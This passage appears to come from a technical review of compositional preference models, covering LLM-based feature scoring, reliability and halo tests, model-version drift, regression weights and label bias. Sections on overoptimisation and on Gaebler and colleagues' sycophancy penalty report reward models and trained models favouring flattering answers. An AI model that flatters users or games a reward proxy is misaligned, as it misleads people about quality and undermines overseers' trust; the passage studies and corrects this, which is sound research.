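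The HelpSteer-2 rating scheme gives a fairer comparison. Models used it to score five properties of the same responses on five-point scales. Reliability for complexity and verbosity was above 0.7 with all seven models. For correctness it ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 and was above 0.7 with only three models. For coherence it ranged from 0.40 to 0.68. Length and complexity can be judged from the text alone, but judging correctness also takes knowledge. Coherence may have the same problem as understandability, since modern chatbots seldom write incoherent replies.

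Choi and colleagues also tried to improve the scores. More detailed instructions generally made them less sensitive to small changes in the prompt but barely affected reliability. Asking for written reasoning as well helped some models and harmed others. On "naturalness", the measure of sensitivity (lower is better) fell from 0.10 to 0.01 for GPT-4o but rose from 0.21 to 0.47 for GPT-4o-mini. Lengthening the scale from three points to five raised reliability for naturalness from 0.57–0.87 to 0.91–0.95, but seven points brought no consistent further gain. A longer scale can separate responses that a shorter one scores the same, though this test doesn't show whether people would draw the same distinctions.

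Adding typos and swapping in synonyms is also a lenient test of rewording. Camuffo and colleagues found larger shifts with more substantial changes, and Choi and colleagues treat a restructured prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran several checks on a single broad rubric in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*. Language models read peer reviews of machine learning papers, scored the reasoning in each on nine dimensions, and labeled it as impression-based, analytical, mixed or not evaluative. The table compares the kappas for that label with those for software checklists.

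| Comparison | Raghavendra and colleagues, checklist items | Chen and colleagues, type of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, repeated | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Different company's model | 0.74–0.84 | 0.58 |
| Different version from the same company | – | 0.14 |
| People | 0.78–0.88 | – |

Agreement was lower for the broad label in both comparisons the studies share. The very low figure is for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave the same label to only 33% of reviews. Sonnet 3.7 agreed much better with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each figure comes from fewer than 90 reviews, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.14 is too large to be explained by the small sample.

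*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of individual features, found more encouraging results. It asked 21 models which of two responses had more of each of 87 attributes, over 50,013 pairs. Even when two models preferred different responses overall, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. That average excludes two models that tended to pick a response because of its position. It also counts only comparisons where each model chose the same response in both presentation orders, which leaves out the cases where a model was least sure.

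In these pairs, the models agreed on 91.5% of comparisons about harmfulness but on only 64.2% about factual accuracy and 66.0% about whether the final answer was correct. Part of this gap comes from the choice of pairs. Two models that disagree about which answer is right will tend to prefer different responses, so pairs with different winners contain unusually many disagreements about correctness. Still, the low agreement on factual accuracy is worrying, because factuality contributed more than any other feature to the Java prediction in Go and colleagues' example. The models agreed on 89.2% of comparisons about hallucination rate, which sounds like nearly the same property as factual accuracy, so the wording of a feature's definition may matter a good deal.

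A model can score a response the same way every time and still be wrong. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score 300 short responses from 0 to 100 for overall quality, three times each. Llama 3 8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, and Qwen2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. But their scores correlated only weakly with the average of nine human ratings, at 0.275 for Llama and 0.340 for Qwen. Llama was more consistent than Qwen but further from the human ratings, and its scores were 23 points too high on average. On mathematics questions, Llama's scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings (0.026).

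Human disagreement can't explain this, because the average correlation between the nine annotators' ratings was 0.967. That is very high for open-ended ratings and suggests that the differences in quality were obvious to people. Both models are small and old by current standards, and overall quality is an extremely broad feature to capture in a single score. A stronger extractor would surely do better, but the experiment shows that a repeat check alone can establish very little.

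### The halo effect

A rater who likes a response overall may give it high marks even on features where it is ordinary. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It can also lower scores, as when Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked irrelevant outputs as less factual. If the halo effect is strong, scores on nine features may contain little more information than one overall score, even though each feature passes its own repeat check.

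Chen and colleagues' scores overlapped across nine dimensions that are supposed to be distinct, including evidence specificity, handling of uncertainty and whether a claim could be proved wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the variation, showed that a single combination explained 65% of it. The strongest correlation between two dimensions was 0.91.

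Scores can correlate without a halo effect, because real qualities go together. For example, a careful reviewer probably both cites specific evidence and admits uncertainty. To isolate the halo effect, Sunkavalli used a statistical model to estimate how good each essay was and how harshly each grader marked. If essays that score higher than predicted on grammar also tend to score higher than predicted on argument, something other than general quality links the two scores.

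Before collecting any data, Sunkavalli registered a comparison between language models grading five skills in the Brazilian essays and trained people grading different skills in American ones. The leftover correlation averaged 0.26 for the models and 0.15 for the people. The gap just exceeded the registered margin of 0.10, which suggested a larger halo in the models, although the plan hadn't specified the exact rule for passing the test.

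A better comparison contradicted that conclusion. Sunkavalli added it after seeing the first result, and acknowledges that a result in the other direction might not have prompted a second test. This time the models graded the same American essays on the same skills as the human raters, and Sunkavalli analysed all the scores together. On one set of essays, the leftover correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.36 for the models and were 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.58 for the models and were 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. No model had a larger halo than the worse of the two human raters on either set.

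The human raters' figures rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59 between the two analyses, although their scores hadn't changed. Because the measure depends so much on the method, it can't show whether models or people have the larger halo, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. The evidence on how to reduce the halo is clearer. Grading each skill in a separate call cut the median leftover correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and lowered it for five of the six models tested.

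Developers can also test for a halo directly by editing responses. If they insert a false date into a well-written response, its factuality score should fall and its readability score should stay the same. If both fall, the readability score partly measures something other than readability.

### Severity and new versions

The models in Sunkavalli's study differed most in severity, meaning how harshly they graded overall. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the Brazilian essays 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. On the American essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient models was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained people differed by about 1%.

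Correlation with human scores did not reveal this, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56. These are low partly because the human scores came from practice websites that don't document who graded what. On the American essays, the best models' correlations with one trained rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69 depending on the set, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the second rater.

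A preference model uses the differences between scores, so a scorer's severity cancels out only if it doesn't vary with essay quality. On two of the four American sets, every model scored weak essays relatively generously and strong ones relatively harshly, which shrinks the differences that a preference model uses. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

About 17% of the variation in the Brazilian scores came from differences in average severity between models, which would cancel in a preference model. Another 14% came from models disagreeing about particular essays, which would not cancel. Differences between repeats of the same call accounted for only 8%. A researcher who ran only the repeat check would therefore miss the disagreement about particular essays, which accounts for almost twice as much variation.

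New versions of a model can behave like different graders. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and average scores shifted in every one:

| Change | Shift in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

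If someone switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 partway through, the same essays would seem to get much worse. In a preference dataset, the switch would do the most damage if one version scored the first response in a pair and the other scored the second. Using the old version throughout would prevent this, but it may not stay available. The platform Sunkavalli used withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Brazilian essays but before it could grade the American ones.

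Researchers can detect such changes by rescoring a fixed set of responses whenever the model might have changed. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift needed about 100. This test compares average scores, so it would miss a version that raised some scores and lowered others by equal amounts. The 33% agreement between Claude versions in Chen and colleagues' study suggests that developers should also compare individual scores. If those have changed, subtracting a constant won't correct them, and the whole dataset needs rescoring with newly fitted weights.

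### Errors that extractors share

Averaging the scores of several extractors works well for reducing their errors if the errors are independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies. The main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

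If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. For averaged scores, the same arithmetic means that nine extractors would remove about 54% of the error variance of a single one, where nine independent extractors would remove 89%.

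A majority vote among the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models had made the same number of errors but independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent models.

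Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the result was similar on two other sets of sentence tasks, and the panel was worth 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the models picked the better of two responses. The result also fits what Rao and Callison-Burch found when they checked whether other models repeated a decision model's confident mistakes. In Tiwari's study, the two small models' scores correlated with each other at 0.531, well above either model's correlation with people.

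Shared errors also inflate some reliability statistics. The intraclass correlation of 0.881 for Wang and colleagues' six models counts whatever the models have in common, including shared mistakes, as real differences between responses. A high correlation is therefore good evidence that a similar panel of models would produce similar scores, but much weaker evidence that the scores are correct. A second extractor helps find ambiguous definitions, but on a fixed budget, the money for a fifth or sixth would be better spent on human labels.

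### Accepting, rewriting or dropping a feature

The sample for these checks needs enough examples of the feature. If 5% of responses have it, 100 randomly chosen responses would contain about five examples. Researchers can run a quick first pass with the extractor to find likely examples for half the sample, then draw the other half at random from the remaining responses. However, changing how common the feature is in the sample also changes kappa. An extractor that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly marks 5% of the other responses would have a kappa of 0.75 if half the sample had the feature, but only 0.55 if 5% did. Researchers should therefore also record the share of real cases missed and the share of other responses wrongly marked.

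A reasonable procedure for each feature is:

1. Score about 300 responses five times with the settings planned for the full run.
2. Score them with two new prompts that a colleague has written from the definition without seeing the original wording.
3. Score them with a model from a different company.
4. Have two people score 150 of them independently, without seeing the extractor's scores or each other's.
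5. Edit a few dozen responses to change only this feature, and check that its score moves and the scores for other features do not.

A feature is ready to use if the extractor agrees with each person about as well as the two people agree with each other, and if the other checks show no large changes. Comparing with the human level is better than requiring a fixed kappa, because people find some features harder to score than others. The comparison is only approximate, since a kappa of 0.75 from 150 responses has a margin of error of about 0.1. The two people must also agree reasonably well, because an extractor that only matches a human kappa of 0.2 captures little of the feature.

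How a feature fails usually suggests how to fix it. If the two people disagree, the definition is probably vague or covers more than one property, so it may need splitting or clearer levels. If the people agree but the extractor doesn't, worked examples of its mistakes, a reference answer or a stronger model may help. If only the repeats disagree, averaging several calls can fix the problem without rewriting. If the edited responses reveal a halo effect, the first thing to try is a separate call for each feature. Each new version needs testing on responses that weren't used to write it.

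If a feature's definition still fails after two or three rewrites, the feature should usually be dropped, because the property may be too subjective to score or the extractor may lack the knowledge to judge it. Keeping the feature can distort the fitted model, since random error in its scores shrinks its weight and can shift credit to related features. Human checks matter even more when a developer keeps a feature for a rare but serious fault and sets its weight by hand. Those checks should concentrate on responses where the fault actually occurs.

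## Fitting, testing and changing the weights

Once the features have passed their checks, a regression is fitted to their scores to produce a preference model. Fitting is quick and routine, but interpreting the weights is harder because a feature can predict people's choices without being a reason for them. This matters most to a developer who wants to change a weight and get a predictable change in behaviour.

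### Regression with a penalty

For pairs of responses, the usual method is logistic regression on the differences between their feature scores. It finds the weights that minimise

−Σ log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + λ Σ w²

The first term is the loss that developers use to train black-box reward models. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. The regression should have no constant term, because swapping the two responses must turn a 72% prediction into a 28% one.

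A common alternative penalises the absolute size of each weight instead of its square, and the choice matters when features overlap. Suppose two features always get the same score and their weights need to add up to 0.4 to fit the data. The squared penalty is smallest when each feature gets 0.2, so it can make an important quality look minor by spreading the weight over several features. The absolute penalty is 0.4 however the weight is divided. When two features are very similar but not identical, the absolute penalty tends to keep one and set the other to exactly zero, which can make a relevant feature look irrelevant.

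Go and colleagues used cross-validation to choose between the two penalties. None of their fourteen published weights is zero, so the penalty didn't remove any features. Cross-validation picks the setting that best predicts held-out choices, which doesn't guarantee that any individual weight is right.

A penalty can also pull weights towards a value other than zero. In the experiments in *From Weights to Words*, about 900 people each made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what they seemed to like, which they could accept or remove. Others could change each statement's strength on a five-level scale. Averaging the answers gives a stated weight w̄ for each dimension, and the fit adds a second penalty, so the total is

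(λ/2) Σ w² + (μ/2) Σ (w − w̄)²

Together, the two terms pull each weight towards μw̄ / (λ + μ). If λ and μ are equal, this is halfway between zero and the participant's stated weight, w̄.

On moral dilemmas, accepting and removing raised accuracy on held-out choices by 4.5 percentage points, and the scale raised it by 2.3 points. On films, the scale added 2.6 points, but accepting and removing made no measurable difference. The statements helped most when the model was fitted to only a few choices.

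### Rankings and sign constraints

Some datasets rank several responses to the same prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry formula to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best response from the whole set, then the best of those left, and so on. For three responses with scores s_A, s_B and s_C, the probability of the ranking A, B, C is

e^s_A / (e^s_A + e^s_B + e^s_C) × e^s_B / (e^s_B + e^s_C)

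With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Gaebler and colleagues collected their rankings this way. They gave a language model Claude's constitution and a set of candidate responses, asked it for the best one, removed that response and asked again. Each model they studied produced 800 rankings of two to nine responses, which amount to about 3,200 separate choices for fitting 89 weights.

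The model that ranked the responses also scored them on the 89 features. The weights therefore describe how Gemma, for example, combines its own scores into its own preferences, and may describe people's preferences poorly. A halo effect would make the fit look better than it is, because the model's overall preference for a response would raise both its scores and its rank.

Gaebler and colleagues compared the fitted models' rankings with those of five black-box reward models. On harmful requests, the fitted models for Gemma and Qwen agreed with the black-box models about as well as the black-box models agreed with each other. The fitted model for GPT-OSS agreed less, with rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.45. The researchers caution that higher agreement isn't necessarily better, since black-box models can reward sycophancy too.

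Regression can give a feature a weight with the wrong sign. In Go and colleagues' GPT-3.5 model, the weight on taking the user's individual preferences into account is −0.056, as though people slightly disliked it. To try to prevent such results, Gaebler and colleagues refitted with sign constraints. They required weights of zero or more for desirable behaviours and zero or less for undesirable ones, and left the two items on political argument unconstrained. The constraints barely changed the agreement with the black-box models or the results of their later experiments.

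Sign constraints are an easy safeguard when the correct sign of a feature's weight is obvious. But a wrong sign can be a warning that the feature overlaps with others or that the extractor applies its definition incorrectly. It therefore makes sense to fit the model unconstrained and investigate any surprising signs before adding constraints.

### The 2023 experiments

Go and colleagues tested their compositional preference model by having it select responses. Flan-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters, wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the preference model picked the one it scored highest. Claude 2 then compared that response with a random one from the same 16, in both orders. A preference model that chose at random should win about half the time.

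The overoptimisation test treats an existing reward model as the true standard and uses its judgements as training labels. It then selects the best reply from larger and larger sets and checks whether the standard's score keeps rising along with the new model's. The rank correlation measures how well the two average scores rise together as the sets grow.

| Preference model | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, SHP | Rank correlation, HH-RLHF | Rank correlation, SHP |
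|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5-XL | 0.742 | 0.580 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Black box, Flan-T5-XL | 0.588 | 0.564 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The fairest comparison is between the two models built on Flan-T5-XL. On HH-RLHF, the compositional model's win rate was 15 points higher, a difference of more than three times its standard error. On SHP, the gap was 1.6 points, well within the margin of error.

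The GPT-3.5 results are weaker evidence than they appear. The win rates come from a single run, while the others are averages of ten. If that run used the same 100 test prompts as the other experiments, its standard error is about four points, so the lead over the black box on HH-RLHF is real, but the lead over the Flan-T5 version may be partly due to chance. The overoptimisation test was also easier for GPT-3.5, because overoptimisation gets worse with more replies per prompt. To save computing time, Go and colleagues used up to 16 replies per prompt for GPT-3.5 and up to 256 for the others.

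Even so, the two Flan-T5 models differ strikingly in overoptimisation. On SHP, picking replies that the black box scored higher had almost no consistent effect on the standard's score. The gap between a model's own score and the standard's widened with more replies for both models, but more slowly for the compositional one.

Go and colleagues also trained pairs of models on separate halves of the data and checked whether they gave the same replies similar scores. The compositional models became consistent with each other after about 500 training pairs, while the black-box models remained inconsistent, especially with little data. Consistency is to be expected from the compositional models, since the labels determine only fourteen numbers. However, both compositional models in a pair used scores from the same extractor, so they would also agree on its mistakes.

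One test used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase every feature description. The Flan-T5 version then won 71.7% of comparisons, down from 74.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. Some paraphrases went beyond synonyms. For example, "is repetitive", which had an awkwardly reversed scale, became "avoids unnecessary repetition", and the descriptions of bias and excessive length changed in the same way. The similar win rates suggest that the final choice of reply is fairly robust to wording, but individual scores may have changed a good deal.

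Using Claude 2 as the judge probably favours the compositional models, because its prompt asked it to rate "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, level of details", and all four have close counterparts on the feature list. The black-box model had to learn what the annotators preferred, which may differ from those four criteria. Go and colleagues acknowledge the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

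All the models writing replies were also small, and their replies included one-word answers that a modern chatbot would rarely give. Picking the best of 16 such replies is much easier than choosing between two good ones. The black-box reward model was not a strong one either. Another reward model, trained on more preference data, won 82.9% of comparisons on HH-RLHF, slightly more than the best compositional model. The experiments support using named features when preference data are scarce, but they don't show that named features beat a black box trained on plenty of data.

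### How much the decomposition adds

Go and colleagues tested whether splitting a language model's opinion into features adds anything, or whether the compositional model does well only because the language model it uses is capable. They started with helpfulness alone and added the other features in order of their weight.

| Features | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 0.707 | 0.030 |
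| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

These results largely support the sceptic. Helpfulness alone gives about three quarters of the full model's lead over the black box, and it needs no preference labels, because any positive weight on a single feature picks the same reply. Go and colleagues suggest that the black box did worse because their dataset was too small for it, while the extractor could draw on its original training.

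The gains from adding features are about the size of the standard errors. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties. On a ten-point scale, several of 16 replies will often share the top score for helpfulness, and almost any sensible second feature would help choose between them. The results also don't show that fourteen features are worse than six, because the penalty already limits the harm from features that add little.

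*From Weights to Words* has better evidence that the choice of features matters. Predictions from its ten named dimensions were 8.1 points more accurate on moral dilemmas and 6.8 points more accurate on films than those from ten random directions in the same embeddings. But ten unnamed directions from principal component analysis did about as well on films and only somewhat worse on dilemmas, so the names make the model readable but account for little of its accuracy.

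The main reason to split overall quality into separate features is therefore to inspect and control what the model rewards. A developer who only needs to select good replies might do nearly as well with one carefully written question about overall quality. The number of features to keep depends on which behaviours the developer wants to see or change, provided there is enough preference data to estimate their weights.

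### When a predictor is not a reason

*From Weights to Words* gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The two differ in class size, academic focus and alphabetical order. A person knows which of these differences could matter, but a regression with a feature for each can explain this one choice equally well with any of them. More choices help distinguish the features only if they don't always vary together.

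Most of the features in Go and colleagues' model are positively correlated, which affects their weights. In the Flan-T5 version, helpfulness alone could pick the winning reply 70.7% of the time, but its weight in the full model is only 0.037, one of the smallest, evidently because other features provide most of the same information. Anyone reading only the weights would conclude that the annotators hardly cared about helpfulness, even though they had been asked to choose the more helpful reply.

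Omitted features distort the weights in a way that can be worked out. Suppose people's choices depend on accuracy, with weight w₁, and on a confident tone, with weight w₂, and the list leaves out tone. The fitted weight on accuracy will be approximately

w₁ + b·w₂

where b is how much confidence rises, on average, with each unit of accuracy. If w₁ is 0.3, w₂ is 0.2 and b is 0.5, accuracy gets a weight of 0.4. The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. The inflated weight predicts well as long as accurate responses also sound confident, but fails when a hesitant response is right.

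Isley and colleagues found what looks like such an effect in their admissions data. A model trained on text embeddings and the officers' scores rated applications 0.64 points lower when they were edited to look as if they came from men. The officers' own scores showed no clear gender bias after adjusting for the rubric's features. Most likely, the model used gender as a proxy for something relevant that the embeddings missed. Isley and colleagues suggest that the same thing could explain why a well-known Amazon hiring tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on prejudice in past decisions.

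A weighted sum also assumes that a feature has the same effect in every response. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt to ten text-based reward models, and found that these features had weak effects individually but mattered in combination. The effect of refusal, for example, depends on the request, so Mu and colleagues used separate feature lists for different kinds of request. Another option is to add a product of two features, such as refusal multiplied by the harmfulness of the request.

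Asking people for their reasons has limited value, because people can recognise themselves in a description that has little to do with how they choose. In the film experiment, participants who could accept or remove statements about their taste clearly preferred the resulting profile to one based on their choices alone, but it predicted their choices no better.

### Testing a reason by editing a response

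A more direct test is to change one property of a response and see whether the preference changes. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with black-box reward models. A language model compares two responses and suggests properties that might explain why the reward model scored one higher, such as breaking a solution into ordered steps. Another model then adds the property to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the property matters, adding it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score.

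Requiring both results guards against edits that push scores in one direction regardless of content. For example, removing almost anything from a polished answer might lower its score, but there would then be no particular reason to expect that adding the same thing to a weaker answer would raise that answer's score.

He and colleagues also trained the explaining model to favour properties that had passed both editing tests. They then evaluated it on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three suggested properties per pair. The explanations correctly predicted which response the reward model preferred in 82% to 92% of cases, depending on the models, but only 38% to 48% of the suggested properties passed both tests.

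So an explanation can predict a preference very well even when changing the property it names doesn't have the expected effect. Some of the failures probably come from poor edits, since a rewrite can miss the property or also change the length and tone. He and colleagues mention a remedy from Reber and colleagues, who rewrite twice to correct for the effects of rewriting. But poor edits are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

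This test takes more work with human preferences, because people have to make new choices, whereas a reward model can rescore an edited response with little compute. It is still practical for a few important features. A researcher could take 200 pairs, edit one response in each to change only how confident it sounds, and collect new choices for both the original and edited pairs. If confidence has a large weight but the edits barely affect the choices, the weight probably reflects something else that is correlated with confidence.

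### Changing the weights

Gaebler and colleagues tested whether changing the weights has a useful effect on a model trained with them, which good prediction alone does not guarantee. In each setting, they prepared several candidate responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored the responses' features once. For each set of weights, they then selected the highest-scoring candidate for every prompt and trained a copy of the language model to imitate the selected responses. The copies' training differed only in the weights used to select those responses.

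They changed political lean by adding

(β/2) × σ × (right-leaning score − left-leaning score)

to the fitted reward. The scores measure how fully a response argues for each side, and σ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidates. With β at 1, a response that scores one level higher on right-leaning argument and one level lower on left-leaning argument gains one standard deviation of reward. Scaling by σ makes it possible to judge how large a change is compared with everything else the reward measures.

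As β rose, all three language models gave more conservative answers. Changing β could move Gemma and Qwen at least as far in either direction as the existing models that Gaebler and colleagues used for comparison. The shift also appeared in seven groups of topics left out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. Another language model judged the answers' political lean, so these results depend on its predictions of what liberals and conservatives would like.

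Gaebler and colleagues tested the trade-off between helpfulness and harm by raising the weights on four helpfulness items together. The trained models became more helpful with harmful requests and, as a result, more harmful. This is unsurprising because they had kept only prompts where annotators judged the more helpful response to be less safe. More usefully, the experiment showed that developers could choose intermediate points on this trade-off without collecting new preferences. It didn't test whether developers could make a model more helpful with harmless requests without changing its refusals.

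Changing one target mostly didn't affect the other. Political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but a higher weight on helpfulness made some of the most conservative models more liberal, especially Gemma. Each combination of weights was trained only once, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

The candidates were also written to differ on the properties under study. Repeated sampling usually gives very similar answers, so for each political question the model was told to argue each side more or less strongly. If every candidate argued equally for both sides, no value of β would change the selection.

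### Correcting a reward for sycophancy

Gemma's fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, while Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gemma was given the full constitution, which discourages sycophancy, when it ranked the responses. The list of weights made visible a problem that the instructions alone hadn't prevented.

Gaebler and colleagues corrected it by subtracting a penalty based on two items, sycophancy and its opposite, "performative independence". To measure the effect, they showed each trained model the same piece of writing twice, once from a user who liked it and once from a user who disliked it, and compared its ratings out of five. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models. Training used only poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for written arguments.

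A sign constraint alone would be a weaker correction. If the developer forbids a positive weight on sycophancy, the fitted weight will normally be zero, so the model stops rewarding sycophancy but doesn't penalise it. Penalising it requires a negative weight, and the developer has to choose its size.

Even the strongest penalty left some sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues attribute this partly to imprecise grading, because a penalty acts on a response's score, which may not match how sycophantic the response is. Suppose an extractor misgrades one response in five. When it compares a sincere response with a sycophantic one, it will give the sycophantic response the better score 4% of the time. It will give both the same score 32% of the time, and the choice will then depend on other features. A larger penalty doesn't change either figure. Gaebler and colleagues suggest averaging several gradings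 of each response, which would reduce random errors but not consistent ones.

### Bias that the features cannot express

In their other experiment on bias, Gaebler and colleagues studied prejudice in the labels. The model had to recommend one of two jobs to a person, one done mostly by women and the other mostly by men. With a probability that they varied from 0 to 1, the researchers flipped each recorded preference that went against the gender stereotype. They then fitted reward models to the altered preferences and trained language models on the responses that the reward models selected.

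With five black-box reward models, more bias in the labels led to substantially more stereotyped recommendations. The bias also spread to film recommendations, which were not part of the training. With the rubric, the share of stereotyped recommendations hardly changed, whether or not sign constraints were used. This fits the explanation that the rubric's discrimination item measures unequal treatment but not who benefits from it.

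However, the two kinds of model didn't receive the same data. The black-box models were fine-tuned on 400 pairs, all from the biased hiring task. The rubric model was fitted to 200 of those pairs and the unaltered rankings from the other three settings, so the hiring pairs made up about 6% of its choices. This dilution may explain some of its stability. The comparison would have been fairer if the black-box models had also been fine-tuned on the unaltered rankings.

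Isley and colleagues' admissions study gives a clearer picture of the mechanism. They took 1,112 real applications, treated the officers' scores as correct, and created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's. They then measured each model's bias by editing the names, pronouns and other signs of gender in an application and seeing how far its predicted score moved. For a model trained on the biased labels, they showed that

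bias = bias with correct labels + 2b × g

where g is how much the edits change the estimated probability that the applicant is a man. A model can pick up this kind of prejudice only to the extent that its inputs reveal gender.

A model given the text embeddings could tell men from women almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.6%, where guessing scores 50%, and g was 0.91. With b at 1, the formula gives a bias of −0.64 + 2 × 0.91, or about 1.2 points in favour of men. With b at 2.5, the bias is 3.9 points, and most applicants score between 10 and 17. At that level of bias, a policy of admitting the top 20% would have accepted almost no women.

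Removing names, pronouns and similar clues before computing the embeddings lowered the AUC for predicting gender only to 81.3%, so the text still contained many subtler signs of gender. The AUC from the rubric's features was 61.7%. The rubric models showed almost no bias at any level of b. Of the methods tested, they also selected the classes with the most women and the highest original scores.

When test labels have the same bias as the training labels, the more prejudiced model can score higher on held-out accuracy. As the bias increased in the study, models that used the embeddings predicted the biased labels better than the rubric models did, but predicted the officers' original scores worse. Most preference datasets have no unbiased labels to reveal this.

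The protection disappears when the bias concerns something the rubric measures. Isley and colleagues showed this by adding a bonus to the scores of applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric records an applicant's subject, so the regression learned to reward those subjects. Editing names and pronouns still had almost no effect on the predictions, because it doesn't change what someone studied, and the rubric models still admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the bonus grew, the original scores of the applicants admitted by the rubric models fell, eventually below those of the applicants chosen with embeddings.

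Preference models have the same weakness. If annotators are too impressed by confident answers and the list includes confidence, the regression will give it too much weight. The developer can see that weight and lower it, as Gaebler and colleagues did with sycophancy, but must first decide that it is too high. That decision is easy for sycophancy, which nobody defends, but much harder for a quality such as confidence or detail, where some weight is reasonable and the data can't show how much.

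## How scoring errors distort the fitted weights

Before lowering a feature's weight, a developer has to know what the weight would be if the scores were right. Random scoring errors shrink the weight and shift part of it to related features. Systematic errors can raise or lower the weight, or even change its sign. Accuracy on held-out choices won't reveal these distortions, because the same extractor scored those responses and made the same kinds of error.

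### One feature with random error

Suppose a response's true factuality, x, adds wx to how much people like it, y. The extractor reports a score s = x + u, where u is random error unrelated to anything else. Linear regression sets the weight to the covariance of the score with y, divided by the variance of the score:

fitted weight = Cov(s, y) / Var(s) = w × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u)) = w × reliability

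Scoring error increases the denominator of the fraction but not the numerator, so the fitted weight shrinks. With a true weight of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.6, the fitted weight is 0.3. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. More data doesn't correct it, so twenty million pairs would give a very precise estimate of 0.3 rather than 0.5.

Standardising the scores, as Go and colleagues did, offsets part of the shrinkage, because noisy scores vary more than the true feature and one standard deviation of the score therefore spans a larger range. The noise multiplies a standardised weight by the square root of the reliability, which is 0.77 when the reliability is 0.6.

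For logistic regression, the result is only approximate. *Testing gene–environment interactions in the presence of confounders and mismeasured environmental exposures* gives two situations in which dividing a logistic coefficient by the reliability roughly corrects it. The first requires a rare outcome and a normally distributed true feature, so it doesn't apply to preference data, where each response wins about half the time. The second requires that the score leave little uncertainty about the true feature.

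The linear formula is also more accurate when weights are small. For a normally distributed feature with reliability 0.6 and a weight of 0.4 per standard deviation, logistic regression shrinks the weight only about 1% more than the formula predicts. For a weight of 2, the extra shrinkage is about 20%. The largest weight that Go and colleagues published is 0.42, so the linear formula is good enough for models like theirs.

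### Differences are noisier than scores

A preference model uses the difference between two responses' scores, and subtraction removes much of what is true in the scores while keeping all the random error. Suppose each score has a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, so 0.8 of the variance is true and 0.2 is error. Suppose also that the two responses' scores correlate at 0.5, because both responses answer the same prompt and perhaps come from the same model. The variance of the difference is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The two errors are independent, so they contribute 0.4 of it, and only 0.6 is true. In general, when both scores have reliability r and correlate at ρ,

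reliability of the difference = (r − ρ) / (1 − ρ) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

If the two scores didn't correlate at all, the difference would be as reliable as the scores. At a correlation of 0.7, its reliability would be only 0.33. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology experiments, where researchers subtract a baseline from each person's score because they expect the two to correlate. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* points out that differences can still be acceptably reliable when the scores are reliable and the true differences are large compared with the errors.

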